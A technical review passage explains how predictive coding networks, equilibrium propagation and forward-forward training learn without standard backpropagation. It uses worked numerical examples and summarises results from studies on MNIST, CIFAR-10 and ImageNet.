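F* = loss / s, with s = 1 + Σ‖W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W_l‖², summed over l = 2 to L

Here s measures how strongly the hidden layers can move the output. In the example s is 1 + 2² = 5, so a loss of 0.5 becomes a settled energy of 0.1. Going downhill on this ratio changes the weights by

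−∇loss / s + (loss / s²) ∇s

The first term is the backpropagation update divided by 5, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. The second term adds nothing to the first weight and 0.08 to the second. A plain PCN therefore follows the ordinary gradient at a reduced rate and also strengthens the connections between the hidden layers and the output while any loss remains.

### A compromise between the forward pass and the target

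The settled activities can also be interpreted simply using target propagation, an older alternative to backpropagation. Target propagation works backward from the correct output to find the activity each layer should have had, called its target, and trains the layer toward it. It computes the targets with inverses of the layers (usually learned approximations), whereas backpropagation uses derivatives. In the example, the hidden unit's target is 1.5, because 2 × 1.5 = 3.

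Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, show that the inference phase ends between the feedforward values and these targets. The hidden unit in the example settles at

h = (1 × 1 + 4 × 1.5) / 5 = 1.4

where the 4 is the square of the second weight. With an output precision of p, the 4 becomes 4p. A weak precision leaves the unit near its feedforward value of 1, which is the limit that Whittington and Bogacz used to approximate backpropagation. A strong precision pulls it toward 1.5, and the PCN then approximates target propagation.

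The exact formula holds only for linear networks, but Millidge and colleagues found the same pattern in three-layer networks with a tanh nonlinearity. The activities became more like the targets during inference, and the prediction errors became less like backpropagation's gradients, when averaged over 50 random initialisations.

They also prove that training a plain PCN leads to a critical point of the ordinary loss, a minimum or saddle point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that the learning rate is small enough and that settling lowers the output loss from the starting activities, as it does after a forward pass. Each inference phase then lowers the loss, each weight change lowers it again, and the process can stop only where no further decrease is possible. When they trained a PCN on 500 MNIST digits, the gradient of the ordinary loss fell almost to zero. On the full dataset,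 PCNs matched backpropagation's accuracy, although the two methods' updates pointed in clearly different directions in every layer throughout training.

As Millidge and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that the two methods find the same minimum. A PCN may not stay at a minimum of the loss if it can't fit the data exactly. Suppose the input 1 appears equally often with targets 2 and 4, so that the best output is 3, and the weights are 1.5 and 2. Backpropagation's updates for the two targets cancel out. In a PCN the updates to the first weight also cancel, but the second weight changes by −0.22 for one target and 0.38 for the other, so it increases by 0.08 on average. With further training the second weight keeps growing and the first shrinks, but the output stays close to 3, so the network computes nearly the same function as its weights change.

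### Using curvature to choose the step

Innocenti, Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method*, interpret the same process as a trust-region method, a form of optimisation. Such a method makes a simple approximation of the loss around its current position and limits each step to the region where that approximation should be reliable. The region can be narrower in directions where the loss's slope changes quickly.

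In a PCN, the inference phase does this for the activities. At the forward pass in the example, the energy falls at a rate of 2 as the hidden unit's activity rises, and the energy's curvature is 5. Dividing 2 by 5 gives a step of 0.4, which takes the unit from 1 to 1.4. The network never computes the curvature explicitly, because the activities stop where the two pulls on them balance. In nonlinear networks this account is approximate, because it ignores terms in the energy beyond second order.

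The main prediction concerns saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum and gradient descent can get stuck for a long time. The two-weight network has a saddle point where both weights are zero. With an input of 1 and a target of 3, the loss at this point has a curvature of 3 in the direction along which gradient descent moves the weights toward the saddle, and −3 in the direction along which it moves them away. For the settled energy, the two curvatures are about 0.9 and −9.9. The PCN's weights are therefore pulled toward the saddle less strongly, and a small movement in the escape direction grows more than three times as fast as it does under gradient descent on the loss.

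Innocenti and colleagues prove that PCNs escape saddle points faster than backpropagation does in any network with one linear hidden unit, apart from degenerate cases. They also prove that the settled energy is flatter than the loss around a minimum, so a PCN slows down near the end of training.

Their experiments used chains of up to 10 layers with one unit per layer. They chose the best learning rate for each method and ran each network from three initialisations. PCNs trained the deeper chains significantly faster when the units were linear or used tanh. With ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, there was no significant difference. This was expected, because ReLU removes the symmetries that create these saddle points. Neither method could train a chain of 15 layers.

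It is less clear how much of this advantage remains in ordinary training. Millidge and colleagues say that PCNs seem to learn faster only with small batches or large learning rates. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), the trust-region theory doesn't depend on batch size, and the experiments suggest that PCNs use curvature with large batches too. But it also compares predictive coding with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are also known to escape saddle points faster than plain gradient descent. PCNs may therefore have a much smaller advantage over the optimisers people normally use.

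### Prospective configuration

A PCN first changes its activities to a state that fits the target better, then changes its weights to consolidate that state, whereas backpropagation changes the weights first and the activities change as a result on the next forward pass. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls the PCN's process prospective configuration and argues that it is how the brain learns.

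Their main example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

The network in this example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, one for sound and one for smell. Every weight is 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1, but the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation sends the sound error back to the hidden unit and reduces both the weight from the input to the hidden unit and the weight from the hidden unit to the sound output. With a learning rate of 0.2, the sound output falls from 1 to 0.64, but the smell output also falls, from 1 to 0.8, because it depends on the same hidden unit.

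In a PCN, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3. At this lower activity the network would predict too little smell, and the resulting positive error increases the weight from the hidden unit to the smell. After one update, the network predicts 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. This is a smaller step than backpropagation takes, but for the same reduction in the sound prediction, the PCN reduces the smell prediction by less than a third as much.

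Song and colleagues measure this interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change needed in the output and the change that learning produces. In this example, it is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for the PCN. In linear networks with 64 units per layer and random weights, backpropagation's target alignment fell as the networks got deeper, while the PCNs' stayed much higher.

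Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain this mathematically for deep linear networks. Let r be the target minus the output. Under backpropagation, a small update changes the output by

Σ a_l M_l r

where M_l is the matrix W_L ⋯ W_(l+1) multiplied by its own transpose, and a_l is a number that depends on the activity of the layer before the connection. The matrices turn r away from its original direction, and this is what causes the interference. In a PCN, the change is

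Σ b_l M_l S⁻¹ r, with S = Σ M_l

If b_l is the same for every layer, the sum of the matrices cancels S⁻¹ and the output moves straight toward the target. S plays the same role here as s in a single-output network.

In the bear's network the two numbers are 1 and 2/3, so the cancellation is incomplete. Multiplying the second layer's learning rate by 1.5 makes it complete, and a small update then reduces the expectation of the sound without affecting that of the smell. Oliviers and colleagues prove that such corrections work in any linear network learning from one example at a time. However, the correction for a layer depends on the feedforward and settled activities of all its units. That information isn't available at a single connection, so the corrected rule is less local than the original.

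The theory implies that the advantage over backpropagation is largest in deep, narrow and pre-trained networks, where the matrices distort r the most. In tests on linear networks, PCNs had near-perfect target alignment when the initial weights kept activity at a similar level across layers. Their alignment got much worse with depth under the default initialisation in the software library PyTorch. In networks with 20 units per layer, PCNs needed fewer examples than backpropagation over whole training runs, even after Oliviers and colleagues searched 100 learning rates for each method. They also report supporting results on three sets of natural images, but describe their evidence for nonlinear networks as preliminary.

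### Where prospective configuration helps

Song and colleagues compared PCNs with backpropagation on problems that animals face, choosing the learning rate separately for each method. Most of their tests used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and small networks with 32 units in each hidden layer. They repeated most experiments with ten random seeds:

- When the networks updated their weights after every image, the PCNs learned faster and reached a lower minimum error. Backpropagation depended more on averaging its updates over a batch.
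- When the networks alternated between two tasks of five classes each, switching every four updates, the PCNs forgot less of one task while learning the other and relearned more quickly.
- When the experimenters shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs every 64 passes through the data, the PCNs adapted better. The difference in average error was particularly large here.
- The PCNs also did better with only a few training images per class.

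In 15-layer networks trained on 60 images per class, test error fell faster with predictive coding than with backpropagation, and the gap increased with depth. The predictive coding networks also earned more reward on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

Song and colleagues also report an advantage for predictive coding in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. To save time, however, they updated the weights at all 16 steps of the inference phase, and they gave backpropagation 16 updates per batch too. Early in the inference phase, a PCN's updates are close to backpropagation's, so this test mixed the two kinds of learning and is weaker evidence for prospective configuration.

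They deliberately kept the FashionMNIST networks small because, they say, much larger networks exceed 95% accuracy whichever learning rule they use, which leaves no room for a meaningful comparison. This is a sensible way to find a difference between two rules, but the difference may not matter in the oversized networks common in machine learning.

Some of Song and colleagues' evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the opposite way on a red one. Later they sometimes felt the "blue" force on a red background, and this changed how they compensated on the next blue trial. They seemed to have inferred the blue context from the force. Song and colleagues reproduced this in a PCN with one hidden unit for each context. The force activated the blue unit during the inference phase, so the weights from that unit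 then changed. Under backpropagation the blue unit stayed inactive, so those weights didn't change.

The researchers fitted the learning rates and the spread of the initial weights to the human data for both rules, so the comparison is fair. They also report the same result in larger, fully connected networks. This result is good evidence that people update hidden beliefs before they learn from an outcome, which textbook backpropagation doesn't do. But other algorithms with an inference step could presumably fit the behaviour too.

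### Why the difference shrinks in wide networks

If a plain PCN follows the loss divided by s, how much it differs from backpropagation depends on s, which depends on the network's size and weight scaling. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2024), in *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width*, studied what happens as layers become very wide. They used the maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that every layer keeps learning and no activity grows without bound.

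Research on deep linear networks has found that a PCN's update lies between the ordinary gradient and a Gauss–Newton update, which is a gradient corrected for an estimate of the curvature. Which one it resembles more depends on how the weights are scaled and on the step sizes used during inference. Under standard settings, the update is closer to the ordinary gradient in wide networks.

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) prove that, in linear networks, the scalings that keep training stable and let every layer learn are the same for predictive coding as for backpropagation. These scalings make each output weight shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units in a layer. The sum of the squares of the N output weights then also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so s approaches 1 and the settled energy approaches the ordinary loss.

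When the depth is fixed, the relative difference between the two gradients is at most proportional to one divided by the width. In residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input, it is at most proportional to the depth divided by the width. Innocenti and colleagues also report close agreement between the gradients in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

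Keeping the usual scaling doesn't avoid the problem. PyTorch's default gives each output weight a variance of about 1/N, so the N squared weights sum to about 1 and s stays well above 1 at any width. But Innocenti and colleagues show that the outputs of these networks grow without limit during training as the width increases, as they do with backpropagation. Another option is to increase the output precision in proportion to the width. In Ishikawa and colleagues' analysis, this gives the scaling rules of a Gauss–Newton-like update. It would keep a wide PCN different from backpropagation by making it more like target propagation.

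Innocenti and colleagues suggest that their result explains how a brain, which is much wider than it is deep, could implement backpropagation using only local updates. This explanation doesn't require the frozen predictions and precise timing of the exact methods. But the result poses a difficulty for prospective configuration, because the differences from backpropagation that Song and colleagues use to explain biological learning disappear in the same limit.

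### Measured differences from backpropagation

In Rosenbaum's MNIST network, plain predictive coding reached a loss and accuracy similar to backpropagation's, even though its updates in the first layers were far from the gradient. Thirty repeats with different random seeds gave similar results. Plain predictive coding failed to train the CIFAR-10 network, where the loss grew steadily.

Li (2026), in *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks*, measured how closely predictive coding's updates align with backpropagation's in networks with 20 fully connected layers and 500 units per hidden layer. An alignment of 1 would mean that the updates point in the same direction. Every version of predictive coding stayed below 0.7 during one pass through the training data, though alignment was higher with width-aware scaling than with standard scaling.

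Li compared standard predictive coding with two versions that divide the network into four groups of five layers and settle the layers at the group boundaries first. PC-PC then settles the layers inside each group, while PC-BP uses backpropagation there, which makes it a kind of block-local training. The accuracies below are on CIFAR-10 after five passes through the data, averaged over five seeds.

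| Training method | Standard scaling | Width-aware scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| Standard predictive coding | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| PC-PC | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| PC-BP | 50.8% | 54.3% |

Part of the misalignment in standard predictive coding arises because only 4 or 5 of the 20 layers received substantial updates. A method that computed the exact gradient in 5 layers and made no update in the other 15 would have an alignment of only 0.5 over the whole network if every layer's gradient were equally large. This can't explain the misalignment of PC-PC, which gave all 20 layers substantial updates. PC-PC also matched backpropagation's accuracy, even though its updates were clearly different.

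Li's results don't contradict the wide-network theory, although it might suggest closer agreement with backpropagation, since these networks are 25 times as wide as they are deep. The theory describes fully settled activities, whereas Li allowed only 30 inference steps for the error to cross 20 layers. In addition, the fast rate of convergence with depth applies to residual networks, which these weren't. The results do show that a PCN can be far from backpropagation under the settings people use in practice.

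### How far PCNs scale

The inference phase still makes PCNs slow to train. Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, put the usual number of inference steps at about five per layer. Even if all the layers could update at once, a PCN would need about five times as many sequential matrix multiplications as backpropagation. To speed up training, they group the training images by class and start each inference phase from the average settled activities of the previous images in that class. On the supervised tasks they tried, this made training up to five times faster, measured in sequential matrix multiplications.

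Depth has been a harder problem. Luca Pinchetti and colleagues describe stability and performance beyond 10 layers as a major challenge for the field. Innocenti and colleagues wrote in 2026 that efforts to scale PCNs, including a 2024 benchmarking study led by Pinchetti, revealed several kinds of instability and at least partly fixed them. The deepest networks they mention were trained with μPC, a method Innocenti and others introduced in 2025 by adapting scaling rules developed for backpropagation. It trained residual networks of more than 100 layers stably, but only on simple classification tasks.

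Innocenti and colleagues begin the 2026 paper by saying it remained to be seen whether PCNs could scale to larger datasets such as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. They then include ImageNet, which is much larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10, in their own experiments, but those experiments test their theory that wide PCNs compute nearly the same gradients as backpropagation. The clearest differences between the two methods still come from experiments with small networks and simple images, which can't show whether a large PCN would learn anything different.

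## How does equilibrium propagation obtain gradients from local activity?

Equilibrium propagation trains a network by letting it settle twice, first without the target and then with its outputs pulled weakly toward the target. Each weight changes according to how the activities of the two units it connects differ between the settled states, so no unit has to represent a prediction error. In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio (2016) proved that these changes follow the gradient of the loss when the pull is weak enough.

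Their main example is the continuous Hopfield network, in which every connection works in both directions with the same weight. Each unit i has a state u_i and a firing rate ρ(u_i), where ρ is a fixed nonlinear function. The energy is

E = ½ Σ u_i² − Σ W_ij ρ(u_i) ρ(u_j) − Σ b_i ρ(u_i)

where the middle sum runs over connected pairs and b_i is a bias for each unit. The first term pulls every unit toward zero. The second lowers the energy when two units with a positive weight between them are active together.

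### Settling twice

In the free phase, the input units stay fixed at the data while all the other units follow gradient descent on E until they stop changing. The values of the output units are then the network's prediction.

In the nudged phase, the network starts from this free state and settles again, this time on the total energy

F = E + βC

Here C is the loss for the current output, and β is a small number that sets the strength of the nudge. The new term acts directly only on the output units. But the connections run both ways, so a change in the output units changes the last hidden layer, which changes the one before it, and so on back toward the input.

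Each weight then changes in proportion to

(1/β) [ρ(u_i^β) ρ(u_j^β) − ρ(u_i^0) ρ(u_j^0)]

where the raised β and 0 mark the nudged and free states. The first product strengthens connections between units that are active together in the nudged state, which is Hebbian learning. The second does the reverse for the free state. Both products use only the activities at the two ends of the connection, so the learning rule is local.

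The network runs the same dynamics in both phases, whereas backpropagation needs a special backward pass. Recurrent backpropagation, which Almeida and Pineda introduced in 1987, computes the same gradient for networks that settle, but its second phase runs a linearised version of the network.

### Why the difference gives the gradient

Scellier and Bengio's shorter proof uses only the chain rule. Let G be the total energy at the settled state, which depends on the weights θ and on β. A small increase in β affects G directly, because β multiplies C, and indirectly, because the settled state moves. But the energy's gradient with respect to the activities is zero at a settled state, so this movement does not change G to first order. The derivative of G with respect to β is therefore C at the settled state. By the same argument, the derivative of G with respect to θ is ∂F/∂θ with the activities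 held fixed. In the Hopfield network, this is −ρ(u_i)ρ(u_j) for each weight.

When a function is differentiated twice, the order doesn't matter, so

d/dθ [C at the settled state] = d/dβ [∂F/∂θ at the settled state]

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient of the loss at the network's free answer. The right side is the rate at which a local quantity changes as the nudge begins, and the two phases estimate this rate. The proof requires a smooth energy and a settled state that changes smoothly with θ and β. The network doesn't need layers, and the loss can be any smooth function.

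For example, suppose a network has a single unit s with energy ½(s − wx)², where w = 1, x = 1 and the target is 3. The free state is s = 1. The gradient of ½(wx − 3)² with respect to w is −2, so with a learning rate of 1 the true descent step is 2. With a nudge, the unit settles at

s = (1 + 3β) / (1 + β)

The local quantity (s − wx)x is zero in the free state and 2β/(1 + β) in the nudged state. Dividing by β gives a step of 2/(1 + β), which is 1.82 for β = 0.1 and 1.98 for β = 0.01. Both are smaller than the exact step of 2 because the pull weakens as the unit approaches the target. Nudging the unit away from the target, with β = −0.1, gives 2.22. Averaging the steps for β = 0.1 and β = −0.1 gives a symmetric estimate of 2.02, which is wrong by 1%, compared with 9% for β = 0.1 alone.

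The theory of small departures from the free state applies to this limit and also explains why weak output precision makes a PCN approximate backpropagation.

### Contrastive Hebbian learning

Contrastive Hebbian learning is an older method that also compares two settled states, but it fixes the output at the target in the second phase instead of nudging it. Its learning rule performs gradient descent on the energy of the clamped state minus that of the free state. Scellier and Bengio explain that this difference can become negative if the two phases settle in different valleys of the energy function, and learning then usually deteriorates. A weak enough nudge avoids the problem by keeping the second state close to the first.

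Xie and Seung showed in 2003 that contrastive Hebbian learning can match backpropagation, but only if the feedback connections are very weak compared with the forward ones. The learning rates must then differ by orders of magnitude between layers to compensate. Equilibrium propagation works with strong feedback and, in theory, a single learning rate.

### The gradient of a different function

The one-unit network has no feedback, so settling gives the same answer as a forward pass. Settling in a Hopfield network generally gives a different answer. Suppose the input is 1, a linear connection with weight w1 = 1 joins it to a hidden unit h, and another with weight w2 = 0.5 joins h to an output unit o. The network settles where h = w1 + w2·o and o = w2·h. The output raises the hidden unit, which raises the output again.

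The table compares this network with a feedforward network that has the same weights. The target is 1, and the learning rate is 1.

| Network and method | Hidden unit | Output | Change in w1 | Change in w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Settling, exact gradient | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Settling, equilibrium propagation with β = 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
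| Settling, contrastive Hebbian learning | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Equilibrium propagation closely approximates the gradient of the settling network, which differs from the gradient of a feedforward network with the same weights because the two networks compute different functions. Claims that equilibrium propagation matches backpropagation usually refer to backpropagation applied to the settling network.

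*Lock-in EP* (2026) points out that later layers in a feedforward network have no effect on earlier ones. In the settling network they do, so holding the output at 0 lowers the hidden unit from 1.33 to 1. An interpretability researcher who alters one layer therefore has to look for effects in both earlier and later layers. Decoding results are also harder to interpret, since a classifier might find the label in an early layer only because later layers sent it back there. The loss depends only on the settled state, so activities recorded before the network settles may not reflect what training optimised.

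### Matching backpropagation through time

Backpropagation through time is the usual way to get the gradient of a settling network. It treats each settling step as one layer of a very deep network whose layers share the same weights, then runs ordinary backpropagation through every layer.

Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time* that equilibrium propagation and backpropagation through time agree step by step. As β goes to 0, the change in activity at the first step of the nudged phase equals the negative of the first gradient computed by backpropagation through time, the second change equals the negative of the second gradient, and so on. The same holds for the weight changes.

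The proof compares how the nudge and the error in backpropagation through time spread through the network. The nudge spreads through the matrix of derivatives that describes how each unit affects the others in one step, while the error spreads through the transpose of that matrix. If the dynamics come from a single scalar function, such as an energy, the matrix is symmetric and the two signals are the same. The network must also have stayed at its steady state for as many steps as the comparison covers.

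In Ernoult and colleagues' simulations, the match was best in networks with one hidden layer and got worse as they added layers, especially far from the output, partly because deeper networks take longer to settle. Accuracy on MNIST was still similar. With one hidden layer, the test error was 2.06% for equilibrium propagation and 2.11% for backpropagation through time. With a convolutional network, the errors were 1.02% and 0.88%, a small gap they attribute to saturated units, which don't pass on the error signal.

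Slow settling had already limited the original experiments. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on MNIST and got error rates of 2% to 3% on new digits, but the free phase took 20, 100 and 500 steps respectively. They also needed a different learning rate for each layer, which they attribute to imprecise settling.

### Correcting the bias

Equilibrium propagation initially failed on images harder than MNIST. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) traced this failure to the error that makes the step 1.82 instead of 2 in the one-unit example. With one-sided nudging, this error is proportional to β and doesn't average out over training examples. They added a third phase with a nudge of −β and compared the two nudged states, which leaves an error proportional to β².

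On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with one-sided nudging had a test error of 86.64%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Choosing the sign of β at random for each update, which cancels the bias on average, reduced the mean error over five runs to 21.55%. One of those runs was unstable, and the other four averaged 12.61%. Symmetric nudging reliably gave 12.45%, and switching to the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 11.68%, compared with 11.12% for backpropagation through time.

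The size of the bias is probably only part of the explanation. In the one-unit example, nudging only away from the target gives a step of 2.22, slightly further from 2 than the 1.82 from nudging toward it. Yet Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, found that nudging away performed about as well as symmetric nudging on small images. They cite a proof that nudging away descends on an upper bound of the loss, so lowering the bound far enough forces the loss down too. In the one-unit example, nudging toward the target descends on the loss divided by 1 + β, which is a lower bound and gives no such guarantee.

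### Exact gradients from larger nudges

When β is very small, noise can hide the difference between the two states. *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations* (Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) removes the need for small nudges by letting β be a complex number. β moves around a circle centred on zero, and the network settles at each point. If the energy is holomorphic, meaning differentiable in the complex sense, a weighted average of the network's response around the whole circle gives the exact gradient, because it keeps the part of the response that is proportional to β and cancels all the higher powers.

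In practice, the method uses a few points on the circle. Two points, β and −β, give the symmetric estimate. In the one-unit example with a large nudge of size 0.5, one-sided nudging gives a step of 1.33, two points give 2.67, four give 2.13 and eight give 2.01. The circle must stay inside the region where the network has a stable state, which in this example means a radius below 1.

The larger nudge helps when units are noisy. With noisy units, ordinary equilibrium propagation had a validation error on MNIST of 88.7% with β = 0.1 and 3.01% with β = 0.4. The holomorphic version with a radius of 0.4 had an error of 1.96%, about the same as without noise. Laborieux and Zenke also ran the holomorphic version with a continuously oscillating teaching signal instead of separate phases. This works if the network settles much faster than the signal oscillates and the weights change more slowly than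 the signal.

They also trained a five-layer convolutional network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. It identified 36.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 37.2% for backpropagation. These runs used only two points, so the result depends on symmetric nudging rather than the exact method. The comparison shows that the settling network can be about as accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the backpropagation baseline was a feedforward network with different activation functions.

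### What the method still requires

Equal weights in both directions are the hardest condition to justify biologically. Laborieux and colleagues trained networks with separate forward and backward weights on CIFAR-10. The earlier learning rule for such networks gave a test error of 75.47%. They reduced this to 13.15% by applying the same changes to both sets of weights and making both decay at the same rate. The two sets converged to the same values during training, so the network still ended up with symmetric weights.

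The learning rule is local in space, but it compares activities from two times, so a synapse has to store the first state while the network settles into the second. Hardware researchers are trying to build this memory into the synapse. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) proposes a synapse with an internal state that settles to the quantity the learning rule uses. *Temporal Contrastive Learning through implicit non-equilibrium memory* describes a network with 500 hidden units that learned to classify MNIST without explicitly storing the free and nudged states.

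### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends equilibrium propagation to generative models. The original method trains the state a network settles into, but flow-matching models generate images by gradually moving noise toward the data, so their training has to control that movement. *FlowEqProp* (2026) introduces GradEP, a version that does this. *PotentialEP* (2026) explains that GradEP uses a second energy whose settled state encodes the gradient of the first, and reports training generative models at CIFAR scale without backpropagation.

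The strongest classification result comes from Kerjan and colleagues, who trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet. The network's top five guesses missed the correct label for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. Its first guess was wrong for 33.81%, compared with 32.35%. To their knowledge, they are the first to use equilibrium propagation on full-size ImageNet. The best earlier result they list for the method, from 2024, is a first-guess error of 54.0% on the 32 × 32 version.

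Their network is a PCN rather than a Hopfield network, so its free phase is a forward pass that leaves no prediction errors. The weight change therefore needs only one nudged state if the sign of β is random. This version needs less computation and had a top-five error of 14.02%. As β goes to 0, the gradient is the one that backpropagation computes for the corresponding feedforward network, but the weight transport problem remains.

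Kerjan and colleagues also compared nudging with partial clamping, which moves the output a fraction of the way to the target and holds it there. The two methods performed similarly on CIFAR-100, but nudging with a cross-entropy loss was significantly better on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. There, switching from squared error to cross-entropy reduced the first-guess error from 70.8% to 60.0%. Equilibrium propagation and backpropagation differed by at most 0.2 percentage points with either loss.

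They conclude that the difficulty of scaling equilibrium propagation in physical systems may come more from those systems than from the learning method. That seems reasonable, since the method came close to backpropagation when they used it on a standard kind of network. But their network is feedforward at test time, so the ImageNet result is only weak evidence of how well, or in what way, a large recurrent network would learn.

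## What does forward-forward training learn without a backward pass?

Forward-forward training, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, teaches each layer to tell real data from "negative" data, which look plausible but are wrong in some way. No error signal passes from a later layer to an earlier one. Unlike in equilibrium propagation, its updates don't approach the backpropagated gradient in any limit.

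### Two forward passes

Each training step runs the network forward twice, once on real (or "positive") data and once on negative data. When the images have labels, Hinton writes the label into the image. *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes this as placing a code for the class in a corner of the image that otherwise contains no information. An image with its correct label is positive, and the same image with a wrong label is negative.

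Every layer has a score called its goodness, which is the sum of its squared activities. The layer's weights change to raise the goodness on positive data and lower it on negative data. The layer's probability that an input is real is

p = σ(Σ h_j² − θ), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

where h_j is the activity of unit j and θ is a threshold. For example, a layer of two units with activities (1, 2) has a goodness of 1 + 4 = 5. With a threshold of 4, p is σ(1), or about 0.73.

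Gradient descent on the layer's own loss then gives a simple rule. On positive data, each weight changes in proportion to 2(1 − p) times the activity of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. On negative data, the factor is −2p. In the example, the factor is 0.54 if the input was positive and −1.46 if it was negative, so the layer learns more from an input it has got wrong. (With ReLU units, inactive units don't change.)

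This avoids the weight transport problem, because the derivative of the goodness with respect to a unit is twice that unit's activity. The rule isn't strictly local, because p depends on every unit in the layer. But p is a single number for the whole layer, much like the neuromodulator that Whittington and Bogacz allow in their definition of locality.

Hinton normalises the length of each layer's activity before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could separate positive from negative images equally well by copying its input, without learning anything. Suppose a positive image produces activities of (1, 2) in the first layer and a negative one produces (0.5, 1). Their goodness is 5 and 1.25, so the first layer separates them well. After normalisation, the second layer can only use differences in direction, meaning the relative activity of the units. Here both patterns become (0.45,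 0.89), so the second layer can't tell them apart.

*A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (Brenig and Timofte, 2023) describes two ways to classify a new image. The slow method tries every label in the corner of the image and chooses the one with the highest goodness. The fast method trains an ordinary classifier on the network's activities.

Negative data are harder to make without labels. For handwritten digits, Hinton combined pieces of two images into a hybrid that has normal strokes but isn't a digit. In *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that such an image should keep the short-range correlations of real images and break the long-range ones, so that the network has to learn about shapes. They report that the method doesn't extend easily to more complex images.

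### A separate objective for every layer

Forward-forward training changes each layer to reduce only that layer's own loss. Backpropagation on the sum of all the layers' losses would also account for how changing a layer affects the goodness of later layers, so forward-forward training doesn't follow the gradient of that sum. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), it in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one network with many.

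Training therefore does not push the first layer to keep information that is useful only to later layers. Hinton's recurrent version lets later layers influence earlier ones, but Brenig and Timofte point out that it needs several passes and so trains more slowly.

Forward-forward training is a good place to look for differences in representation, but those differences are hard to interpret because the method both replaces the usual loss with goodness and blocks gradients between layers. A fair test has to make these changes one at a time.

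### Sparse activity

The best-known finding about activity inside these networks is that it is sparse, with only a few units responding to any given image. Tosato and colleagues reported in 2023 that the active units form ensembles specific to each category, which they compare to the responses of sensory cortex. Networks trained by standard backpropagation didn't show this. But networks they trained with backpropagation on the forward-forward objective also became sparse.

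This control is more informative than the original finding. If networks trained on the same objective with a backward pass also become sparse, then blocking the gradients isn't necessary for sparsity.

Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, a group report, gives a mathematical reason. Yang uses the Hoyer score for a layer of n units:

S = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√n − 1)

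Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the activities and ‖h‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four units, (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, (0, 0, 1, 2) scores 0.66 and (0, 0, 0, 3) scores 1.

Lowering the goodness of a batch of images subtracts a mixture of the batch's activity patterns from each image's active units, with similar images weighted more heavily. If the mixture is fairly even across units, the weaker units lose a larger share of their activity. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each unit of (1, 3) leaves (0.5, 2.5), where the stronger unit dominates more. Raising the goodness does the opposite, so positive data alone wouldn't produce sparsity. Yang derives a condition under which an image's activity becomes sparser when training combines positive and negative data. On MNIST, usually more than half the images in each group satisfied it.

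The proof assumes a very wide layer of ReLU units with random initial weights, and a simplified loss without the sigmoid. It doesn't explain why most images meet the condition. It concerns a single layer, and the forward-forward and backpropagated gradients of that layer's own loss are the same. Yang's explanation therefore doesn't depend on locality, which fits the control by Tosato and colleagues.

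Sparsity also varies between forward-forward methods. *A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (2024) found that a symmetric variant had clearly sparser activity than Hinton's original. Networks trained with the original tended to use all their neurons about equally across the dataset, even though each image activated only some of them. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also reports highly selective activity in networks of spiking neurons, with clear boundaries typically separating the clusters for different classes.

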